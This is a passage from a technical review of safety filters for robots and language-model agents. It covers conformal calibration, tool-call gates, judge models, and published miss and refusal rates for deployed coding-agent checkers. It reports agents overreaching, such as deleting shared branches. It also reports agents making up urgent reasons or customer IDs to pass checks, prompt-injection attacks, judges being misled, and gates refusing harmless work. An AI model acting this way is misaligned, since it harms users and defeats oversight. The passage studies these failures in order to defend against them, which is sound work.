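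| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 57% |
| Planner with constraints but no error margins | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Planner with calibrated margins | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |

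The two bottom rows are the best evidence for the margins, because both planners use the same world model and classifier. The comparison with the reachability filter is harder to interpret. In the rope task, using that filter was less safe than using no filter, and Nath and colleagues report that its value function did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained this version themselves, so the result may be due more to its training than to the method.

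The guarantee is much weaker than the results. For the rope, the allowed failure probability was 40%, so the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance of staying in range, and only for one ten-step plan. The recorded rope episodes lasted about 80 steps on average. The planner needed 0.65 s per step, while the recordings had a step every 0.05 s. Tests on real robot arms used only the version without safety constraints.

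### From one step to a whole episode

A 5% miss rate per step offers little protection over a long episode. If a robot proposes a hazardous action at each of 50 steps and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Even if the misses are not independent, the chance of at least one cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so a miss rate of 0.1% per step keeps it to at most 5% over the 50 steps.

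Under the calibration rule given at the start, a target miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out hazards (0.001 × 1,000 = 1), compared with 19 for a single step at 5%. If at most five of the 50 steps can be hazardous, a miss rate of 1% and 99 hazards are enough. Calibrating a filter for a robot that makes 15 decisions a second, each potentially hazardous, would require 179,999 held-out hazards for a ten-minute episode. The same arithmetic applies to calibrated judges that check a software agent's tool calls.

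A threshold calibrated on 999 hazards is still fragile, because it equals the lowest danger score among them. One harmless action mislabelled as a hazard could make the filter refuse almost everything. The 0.1% miss rate is also an average over possible sets of 999 hazards. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, note that the true rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution. With 999 hazards and a 0.1% target, the true miss rate has about a 13.5% chance of exceeding 0.2%.

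Adding up the chance of a miss at each step overstates the risk for an episode when misses tend to occur together. If a filter can't recognise a certain bottle, it may miss the hazard at all 50 steps or at none, in which case the chance of a miss during the episode is no higher than at one step. Tabbara and colleagues avoid the addition by calibrating on whole episodes. They run the filtered robot from randomly chosen starting states and record the lowest safety margin in each run. With 99 runs, the chance that a new run will have a lower margin than the fifth-lowest is at most 5%. If that fifth-lowest margin is 0.2 m, a new run has at least a 95% chance of keeping a distance of at least 0.2 m for the whole episode.

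This takes far fewer examples, but it requires running the finished system, and some of those runs may end in failure. If the fifth-lowest margin is negative, the engineer learns only that the filter isn't good enough. Any change to the filter requires new runs.

### Bounding a long-run average

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee is weaker. Huriot and colleagues' filter counts an error when it overestimates the safety value by more than the current allowance. It adjusts the allowance by the same rule as Cao and Bansal's filter, in which a level starts at 0.2, falls by 0.04 after an error and rises by 0.01 otherwise.

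At zero or below, the allowance becomes infinite. The filter switches to the fallback policy and no error is possible, so the level can never drop below −0.04. If E errors occur in T steps, then

0.2 − 0.04E + 0.01(T − E) ≥ −0.04

and E is at most 0.2T + 4.8. The filter can make at most 14 errors in 50 steps and 204 in 1,000. The excess over 20% becomes negligible in a long run, whatever happens to the environment.

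The bound holds even for a value function that produces random numbers, so it can't strongly guarantee safety. It allows several errors in a row, though a single one may be enough to cause a crash. The two estimates can also agree and both be wrong, as in the slippery area. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that control methods based on adaptive conformal prediction generally provide no probabilistic guarantee.

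The method can still help in practice. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, Huriot and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 steps had a learned safety value below the threshold. The average was 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one. Both filters also cut the number of goals reached from 5.9 to about 1.2. The step counts come from the learned value function, so they don't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

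### How a filter invalidates its own calibration

These statistical guarantees, except the adaptive method's, require new situations to resemble the calibration data. A filter makes this difficult because its decisions affect which situations the robot encounters. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the safety margin determines how the robot behaves, and the robot's behaviour determines the errors that engineers use to calculate the margin.

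They give an example where this makes a safe system fail. A position x has to stay at zero or above. The model predicts that a command u moves x at speed u, but the actual speed is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. Suppose each calibration run lasts one second, starts with x between 0 and 1, and always uses the command −1. This moves x away from zero, so every run is safe. In 95% of these runs, the prediction error never exceeds 6.3.

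A barrier filter with this margin is meant to push x up when x is close to zero. When x is zero, the filter requires a command of at least 6.3, which actually drives x below zero, and the prediction error is at least 12.6, twice the margin. If the barrier may fall at a rate of at most x, every run fails within about 0.12 s. The calibration was correct for the runs that produced it, but those runs contained no commands like the ones the filter gives.

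Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' remedy is to change the filter in small steps. They collect new data with the current version, recompute the margin, and add an allowance for how much the next version could increase the error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea for planning around other agents that react to the robot. The allowance depends on how sensitive the real system is to a change of policy, which is hard to bound for a robot that touches objects. Every update also requires new runs.

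A new task policy causes the same problem even if the filter doesn't change. Nath and colleagues calibrated their planner on data from expert controllers, but the planner chooses different actions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and calibrates each one separately, adding an allowance based on the region's size and how quickly the prediction error can change within it. The number of regions would grow with the number of latent variables as fast as the grids that limit classical reachability.

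If engineers know how the distribution has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new situations. The weights are probability ratios, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of computing them in high-dimensional spaces has limited the method. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage depends only on how the distribution of the policy's errors changes, so starting the robot farther from the obstacles may leave the guarantee intact.

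The environment can also drift while the robot and its filter stay the same. The same paper describes detecting this drift by ranking each new example against the old ones. If the examples are exchangeable, the ranks should look random. A test that accumulates evidence against exchangeability can warn engineers that the calibration is out of date. But the test needs examples with known outcomes, and hazards may be too rare for it to give a quick warning.

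Long episodes make drift more dangerous because they require low miss rates. Suppose a filter has a miss rate of 0.1% per step, and then drift introduces a new kind of hazard that makes up 0.5% of all hazards and that the filter always misses. The miss rate rises to about 0.6%, and the bound for 50 steps rises from 5% to 30%. To detect the change from hazards alone, engineers would have to notice a new kind that makes up one in 200.

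## Checking a software agent's tool calls before they take effect

A software agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or transfers money. A *tool-call gate* is a safety filter that allows, blocks or rewrites each call before it takes effect. The gate can often use the real state, because the program that runs the tools can keep an exact record of every call and its effect. A filter that works from a latent state lacks this information, which explains much of what engineers cannot prove about the latent state.

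Each part of the classical filter has a direct counterpart in a software agent. The action is a tool call with its arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. The state is the record of past effects, and the failure set is the set of records that are unacceptable under a written policy. The fallback policy is usually to block the call and do nothing else.

Doing nothing is a safer fallback for a software agent than for a car. A car that keeps rolling at 20 m/s will hit the obstacle, so its unsafe set is larger than its failure set. But an assistant that has obeyed a spending limit so far cannot break it by spending nothing. For rules like this, the unsafe set is no larger than the failure set, so the gate only has to check whether the proposed call would break the policy.

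The gate needs the whole record of calls, because a single call may look harmless. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. The agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but the new cargo description mentions ammunition, and an aircraft that carries ammunition must not fly under a medical marking. To refuse the last call, the gate needs a record of the marking and the route, and a way to interpret the cargo description. It tries each call on a copy of the state and carries it out only if the result obeys the policy.

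### A gate compiled from a company manual

Many companies already have written procedures, but they wrote them for people. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn such a manual into a gate. Their example is an agent that books business trips under three rules:

- Check the distance before making any booking.
- Do not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

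Without a gate, agents often invented an urgent reason so that they could book business class, or never booked anything.

A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, the notation that shields use. The first rule becomes

¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W distance(x, y)

Here x and y are the start and the destination, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and W means "until, if ever". The agent may not book a train or a flight from x to y until it has checked the distance from x to y, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Another formula requires the agent to make the requested booking eventually. The rule about business class concerns the arguments of a call, so a constraint solver handles it. A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions.

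Like the shield for the water tank, MENTOR then builds and solves a game between the agent and its environment. The solution marks the calls after which the agent could no longer obey the manual, and the calls that bring the agent closer to something it still has to do.

Suppose the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance. The gate blocks the call, returns the rule and suggests the distance check. The distance is 700 km, so the agent may book a flight. If it then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the gate blocks that call too and suggests economy. The gate also stops the agent from finishing before it has made the booking, unless the agent reaches its call limit.

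Some of the facts are in ordinary text, so a second language model has to turn them into labels, for example by deciding whether the user's request gives an urgent reason. The gate's decisions follow strictly from the rules only if these labels are right.

AgentSpec enforces rules that people write in a special-purpose language. Progent limits an agent's privileges with symbolic rules, which a language model can write during the task. ShieldAgent combines its rules through probabilistic reasoning. DynaGuard has a language model judge each call instead of using formal rules.

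Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three of these systems. The table gives their results for agents that use Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on two sets of about 50 tasks each. Each figure is the share of tasks that the agent completed in line with the manual in all five attempts. This measure is demanding because an agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

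| Gate | Company operations | Online retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR, controlling the agent's output | 57% | 25% |
| MENTOR, giving written advice | 72% | 40% |

The standard errors are about five to seven percentage points, so the difference between 62% and 72% could be due to chance, but the difference between 19% and 40% is unlikely to be. AgentSpec is the most informative comparison because its rules came from the same translation process as MENTOR's. Anand and colleagues attribute much of the gap to MENTOR's advice. Agents under the other gates often made the same blocked call repeatedly.

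The other version of MENTOR intervenes while the agent is writing a call. It sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of useful ones. This worked better for Llama 3.1, a weaker model that often failed to follow written advice. Its results rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

The translation of the manual is the weakest part. One model proposes formulas, another writes test cases, and the process normally ends when the two agree. Their agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that language models kept the original meaning in only 25% to 34% of translations on one benchmark. That benchmark used a planning language instead of temporal logic, but the danger is the same, and a gate will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as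 a correct one.

### Rules a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies any gate could enforce, however well someone built it. The example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

- Never email private data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
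- Send nothing more after the user revokes access.

A gate can block every transfer that would break the spending cap, and no others, by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $100 and the assistant has already sent Ana $60 today. A transfer of $30 brings the total to $90, so the gate allows it. A further $20 would bring it to $110, so the gate blocks that, but it would still allow $10. The rule about revoked access is even simpler to enforce, because the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

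No gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it must allow or block each payment the assistant proposes before any confirmation could arrive. Blocking may stop a payment that would have been confirmed, and if the gate allows one that is never confirmed, the money has already gone.

Ray's theorem generalizes this distinction. A *safety property* is a rule for which every violation reaches a point where nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. The spending cap is a safety property because a total of $110 stays above $100 whatever happens next. A missing confirmation could always still arrive, so the confirmation rule is not a safety property.

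The theorem requires two things of a gate. It must be *sound*, meaning that it never lets the record of effects break the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it never changes a sequence of calls that obeys the rule. A gate with both properties exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and a certain kind of automaton can recognise which records are still acceptable. The automaton has finitely many internal states, a fixed number of memory slots, and a counter for each recipient or other key. (The theorem leaves out rules that no sequence of calls could obey.)

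One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any call that would take the automaton into a forbidden state. The other half generalises the payment example. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of calls breaks it even though every beginning of that sequence could still have continued acceptably. A transparent gate has to allow each call in the sequence, because an acceptable continuation is still possible after it. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence and is not sound.

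A filter that can rewrite calls can enforce only the same rules as one that blocks them, although replacing a bad call with a useful one can be less disruptive than blocking it. Delaying calls would make more rules enforceable. For example, a program that queues each payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the confirmation rule, but only if the payment can wait.

A stricter rule will often work instead. A gate can forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which leaves at most one unconfirmed payment. MENTOR treats its booking requirement in much the same way. It can stop the agent from finishing before it has booked the trip, though it cannot make the agent book it.

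### When the state changes after the check

An exact rule can still fail if something changes between the check and the effect. Suppose two assistants share an account that has already sent Ana $60, and both propose sending another $30 at once. Each check gives a total of $90, both transfers go through, and Ana receives $120 in all.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on a real database. Their agents performed sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, while another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. When the gate checked the data first and wrote to the database in a separate step, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe write. Because the experiment forced this timing, the figure is a poor guide to how often such collisions happen in practice.

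A cautious gate can block a write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. This prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked 80% of the calls where the change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit log. A gate triggered by any change in the database blocked all of those calls.

The best gate checked the safety condition itself, in the same database operation as the write. It allowed no unsafe writes in the main tests and blocked none of the calls affected by harmless changes. But the written condition, like a robot's failure set, covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that it did not cover, and all five got through.

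One design of the gate relied on the agent to report the version number of the record it had read. Some models reported the wrong number, and when another program had just updated the record to that version, the gate allowed an unsafe write. This happened in 4.9% of decisions. It never happened when the program running the tools tracked the version itself.

### Rule sets that no program can check

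A company with hundreds of rules might want to check whether a set of them can ever block anything, since a set that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. A rule set could therefore imitate a chosen program, advancing it one step with each tool call, and block a call only when the program stops. A checker that could determine whether such a rule set ever blocks a call could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

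It is impossible to predict, before an agent runs, whether a rule set will ever affect a call, but enforcing the same rules is easy because the gate only has to compute one step for each call.

The problem disappears if the rule language is more limited. Ray describes a version in which counters can only go up, each recipient's counter affects only that recipient, and rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. With a cap of $100 and whole-dollar amounts, the checker can then treat all totals above $100 as the same, which leaves 102 cases. It can also examine a single recipient instead of all of them, because recipients do not affect one another.

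A checker for this language needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, but it may take a very long time to run. The language can express spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to log in before opening a file, and the rule about revoked access. It cannot express a cap on net spending, in which refunds lower the total, or a rule that compares the amounts sent to two recipients. Designers of rule languages for agents have to decide whether being able to express such rules is worth losing the automatic check.

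### Private data and a fallible judge

The rule about private data is a safety property, since nobody can unsend an email. The gate can look up the recipient in the approved list, but checking the email for private data requires interpreting the text. For that, the gate has to send the email to a *judge*, usually another language model, which returns a risk score. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold.

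Lowering the threshold for blocking an action reduces missed hazards but increases false refusals, sometimes steeply. Suppose a judge gives a high score to 80% of emails with private data and 10% of harmless ones, and a low score to the rest. Blocking every high-scoring email misses 20% of hazards and refuses 10% of harmless emails. To cut the miss rate to 5%, the gate must also block three quarters of the low-scoring emails at random, which raises the share of harmless emails refused to 77.5%.

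The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, shows that no method using the same information can do better than this. Repeating the question or wrapping the judge in more software doesn't help unless it adds information. Ray points out that extra information, such as the conversation history, can only improve the best possible judge, but it may still make a particular language model a worse judge.

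To measure the trade-off, Ray gave 23 judges 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Ninety-seven of the instructions were ordinary user requests and 35 were things an attacker might want. Ray then set each judge's threshold by conformal calibration. At a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything.

That result is due to too little data, not to the quality of the judges. Ray calibrated on half of the violations at a time, which gave 17 or 18 examples, but a 5% target requires at least 19.

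The results at a 10% target are more informative about the judges. Gemma 2, an older Google model with 9 billion parameters, missed 1% of violations but refused 78% of ordinary requests. The judges saw only the instructions, without the tool calls or anything that had happened before. In a separate test with 60 written-out tool calls and the same 10% target, the results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 refused 3% of harmless calls, the 3-billion version refused 58%, and the half-billion version refused all of them.

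A judge also has to consider who asked for an action. Ray tested three Qwen models on 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same text. The instruction came from the user in one case of each pair and from an unauthorised outside source in the other. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and the smallest model in none. Outsiders can also write text that misleads the agent, the judge or both, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary examples gives no guarantee against such text.

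### What the agent does after a refusal

A threshold tested on recorded calls may perform differently in use, because an agent usually tries something else when the gate blocks a call. Ray gives an example of two systems, A and B, in which an agent makes two calls. Half of the first calls are violations, and the judge cannot tell which. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks the first call, the second is still harmless in system A but is a violation half the time in system B.

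Without a gate, the two systems produce identical records. A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first call in both systems, and in system B it must also block the second. It blocks an average of 0.5 harmless calls per episode in system A and 1 in system B. No analysis of calls recorded without a gate could reveal this difference, and filters for robots have the same problem.

A gate can also block fewer harmless calls if it remembers the scores of calls it has already blocked. In another of Ray's examples, the agent tries again after a block. The second attempt is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it did not, but the judge gives the second attempt the same score in both cases. If violations may get through in at most 5% of episodes, a gate that remembers the first score must block an average of 0.55 harmless calls per episode.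 A gate that uses only the current score and the number of the attempt must block 0.86, and a gate with a single fixed threshold must block 1.14.

Ray then ran a complete agent on AgentDojo, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 choosing the tool calls. Every episode included an attempt to divert the agent from its task. The table shows the results for 949 episodes under each condition.

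| Judge in the gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but mostly by preventing the agent from doing much. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate still blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The gate with the larger judge interfered much less with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the table does not show that smaller judges are safer.

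When Ray repeated 389 of the episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call sometimes led the agent into a different violation. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since results varied slightly between repeated runs.

All the judges in these closed-loop tests are small models from 2024. The panel of 23 included some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but none of those that companies now use to check their agents. The serious drawbacks of Ray's gates are therefore a poor guide to what a current judge can do.

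### Error rates of deployed checkers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for gates that check their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a gate that replaces most requests for the user's approval. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, checks most other actions, such as running a command or connecting to another service.

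The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't argue the judge into approving a bad call. In Anthropic's tests, hiding this material also made the judge better at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, such as deleting branches on a shared server when the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches".

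The judge works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the call before deciding whether to block it.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls refused, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

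The second stage removes nearly all the false refusals but more than doubles the misses. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge's output identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

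At a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a gate that checks 200 harmless calls in a long session has a 55% chance of refusing at least one, assuming its mistakes are independent. The gate therefore gives the agent the reason for each refusal and lets it continue working. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the gate stops the agent and prompts the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with human approval. During a coding study, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests in normal use, and the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17%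 early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests.

The comparison supports replacing a tired reviewer, but a gate that lets 11% of dangerous commands through is still far from reliable. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more information about the files and servers it was protecting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

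OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes using a judge model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to check only the actions that reach outside the sandbox. The judge approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Out of 10,000 typical actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the judge, which refuses seven. After four of these refusals the agent finds an acceptable alternative, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

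Trębacz and colleagues warn that their gate does not guarantee security. People testing it found ways to mislead the judge, and an agent that hid its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, which the judge does not monitor.

These gates refuse far fewer harmless calls than Ray's did. Their judges are stronger and have access to the user's request, but the tests also differ, and miss rates depend heavily on which hazards are tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Claude Code's gate missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions and refused 19.8% of the permitted ones. This is a second-hand account of only 253 actions, but it suggests that 17% would be a poor estimate of the miss rate wherever the limits of the user's permission are unclear.

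None of the published rates is a conformal bound, and each applies to a single action. The chance of missing at least one hazardous call grows with the number of such calls in a session, as it does for a robot.

### Why blocking is not enough to finish a task safely

A gate that blocks every violation can still leave the user's task undone. Dantas and colleagues list this among the main findings of their survey, but they note that it rests on a single study. They also give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

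*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The same small open model planned each step, wrote the tool call and then checked it against the company's policy. If the call failed the check, the model could revise it. The check rejected at least one call in up to 94% of episodes. (The abstract presents this figure as a share of violations, but the paper defines the measure as a share of episodes.) Even so, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

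Many of the tasks agents completed were unsafe, mainly because the agent had made up a customer's ID to pass the identity check. After a refusal, the better of the two models completed the task in at most 21% of episodes, and almost none recovered in the harder shop tasks. The extra checks also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

The gate's design explains part of this. After three refusals in a row, it accepted the agent's last proposal to let the episode continue, so some of the violations were calls that the judge had already rejected. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might respond better to a refusal.

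Other results are more encouraging. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent that ignored the policy broke it in most missions without a gate and in none with one. About four in five of the episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome. MENTOR's results suggest that the agent's chances improve when the gate proposes a permitted next step. Some researchers also train a model to recover from the refusal.

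## Predicting consequences and recovering in language-model agents

A gate that checks only whether the proposed call breaks a rule can act too late. Suppose a shopping cart holds items priced at $40, $35, $30, $5 and $5, the budget is $50, and an agent can remove two items before the shop charges for the rest. Removing a $5 item first breaks no rule and even lowers the total, but the agent can then get the total no lower than $70 with its second removal. A filter has to refuse that first removal, while a total of $40 is still possible.

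Unlike the assistant with a spending cap in the previous section, this agent cannot stay safe by doing nothing, because the shop will then charge $115. As with the braking car, the unsafe set is larger than the failure set. The filter needs a fallback policy that removes the right items, since refusing actions isn't enough either.

Some harm appears long after the action that caused it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a Python project to run by changing the whole computer's Python version. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system.

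### A filter trained on outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the latent safety filter to text. Its filter, ReGuard, receives a written description of the situation, such as the contents of a shopping cart or the distances and angles from a car to nearby obstacles. The latent state is a language model's encoding of this text. In the driving test, it consists of 370 lists of 1,024 numbers, about 379,000 in total.

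Failure depends on what happens in the world, not on the words the agent uses. For the shopping cart, the failure score ℓ is the budget minus the total. For the car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A simulator calculates ℓ exactly during training, but ReGuard works only from the text.

ReGuard is a version of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A language model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and tends to choose high-scoring ones. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model in the simulator, using the discounted safety Bellman equation, so that these scores became safety values. One network can then serve as both monitor and fallback policy. Suppose it scores steering left at 0.4, going straight at −0.2 and steering right at −0.6. If the task policy proposes going straight, the filter blocks it because its score is negative,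 and steers left instead, which has the highest score.

When the output is a whole sentence, each token counts as an action, but ℓ changes only once the sentence is complete. A model trained this way can easily produce gibberish, because ℓ does not reward grammar. To prevent this, Pandya and colleagues restrict each choice to the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. The usual remedy, penalising the model for departing from its original scores, would shift the safety values, so zero would no longer mark the edge of the unsafe set.

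For longer text, they also blend the two sets of scores. ReGuard picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp[(Q_base + β Q_safe) / T]

Q_base is the original model's score for the token, Q_safe is the token's safety value, and T controls how random the choice is. The weight β is 38 because the original scores are typically 20 to 30, while the safety values are about 0.5 to 1. With T at 1, an extra 0.1 of safety value makes a token about 45 times as likely relative to its alternatives. With β at zero, ReGuard would choose tokens exactly as the original model does.

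### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car travels at 10 m/s along a track with two obstacles, and the model chooses every half second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each model drove the whole way by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
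| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |

Because a pure safety filter is not designed to reach the goal, Pandya and colleagues changed the value function for this test so that it is positive only if the car can still reach the end of the track without failing.

ReGuard was better at driving than at predicting whether an action was safe. It accepted 99% of the actions after which its own fallback kept the car safe, but it missed 44% of those after which the fallback failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover. GPT-5 had the opposite problem, recognising 92% of the unsafe actions but accepting only 2% of the safe ones.

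The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to recover from text descriptions, but not that a current large model would need this training. GPT-5 ran here with as little reasoning as possible, and OpenAI has since replaced both it and GPT-4o with stronger models.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to stay within a $50 budget. After 150 hours of training on a graphics card, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Three small Llama models succeeded with four or five, but a difference of two carts could easily be luck.

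In the third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other did the opposite of ReGuard's advice unless the advice sounded urgent. ReGuard intervened when it gave the driver's intended action a low safety value.

| Simulated driver | Filter | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Steps with advice |
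|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| No special instructions | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Follows only urgent advice | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should steer, so the experiment tested persuasion and timing. For the driver that followed only urgent advice, ReGuard emphasised the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. The driver without special instructions reached the goal in 84.9% of runs when ReGuard gave advice at every step. Much of the gap between that and 64.2% probably comes from the monitor failing to trigger when it should have. The original Llama model, given the same hint, reached 82.4% with advice at every step, so the training added little for this driver.

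### Why a good fallback can come too late

Adding a fallback to an existing monitor did not give the same protection when Pandya and colleagues tested it. The monitor was a driving version of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, which they trained on 200,000 examples to predict whether an action would cause a failure at the next step. The fallback was a model trained to imitate the filter that was given the true state. It reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, but combining it with the one-step monitor barely improved on having no filter.

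The geometry of the test explains why. The car travels 5 m between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 m. If it is heading for the middle of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m, it has to start turning at least 8.4 m before the edge. When the car is 10 m from the edge, the one-step monitor accepts going straight because the next 5 m are clear. At 5 m from the edge, the monitor rejects going straight, but by then no fallback can turn sharply enough. ReGuard's monitor and fallback are trained together, so the monitor's scores depend on whether that particular fallback can still avoid the obstacle.

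The one-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when its only fallback was to stop, but this was because the simulation ended whenever the monitor rejected an action. A real car at 10 m/s would have kept moving. The agents also reached the goal no more often than they did without a filter. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three Llama agents, and Pandya and colleagues did not have to retrain it for any of them.

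### Reachability on a model's activations

A filter can also work inside the language model, before the model finishes its sentence. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use the activations of layer 20 for the latest token as the latent state. They assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, so each latent state leads to exactly one next state.

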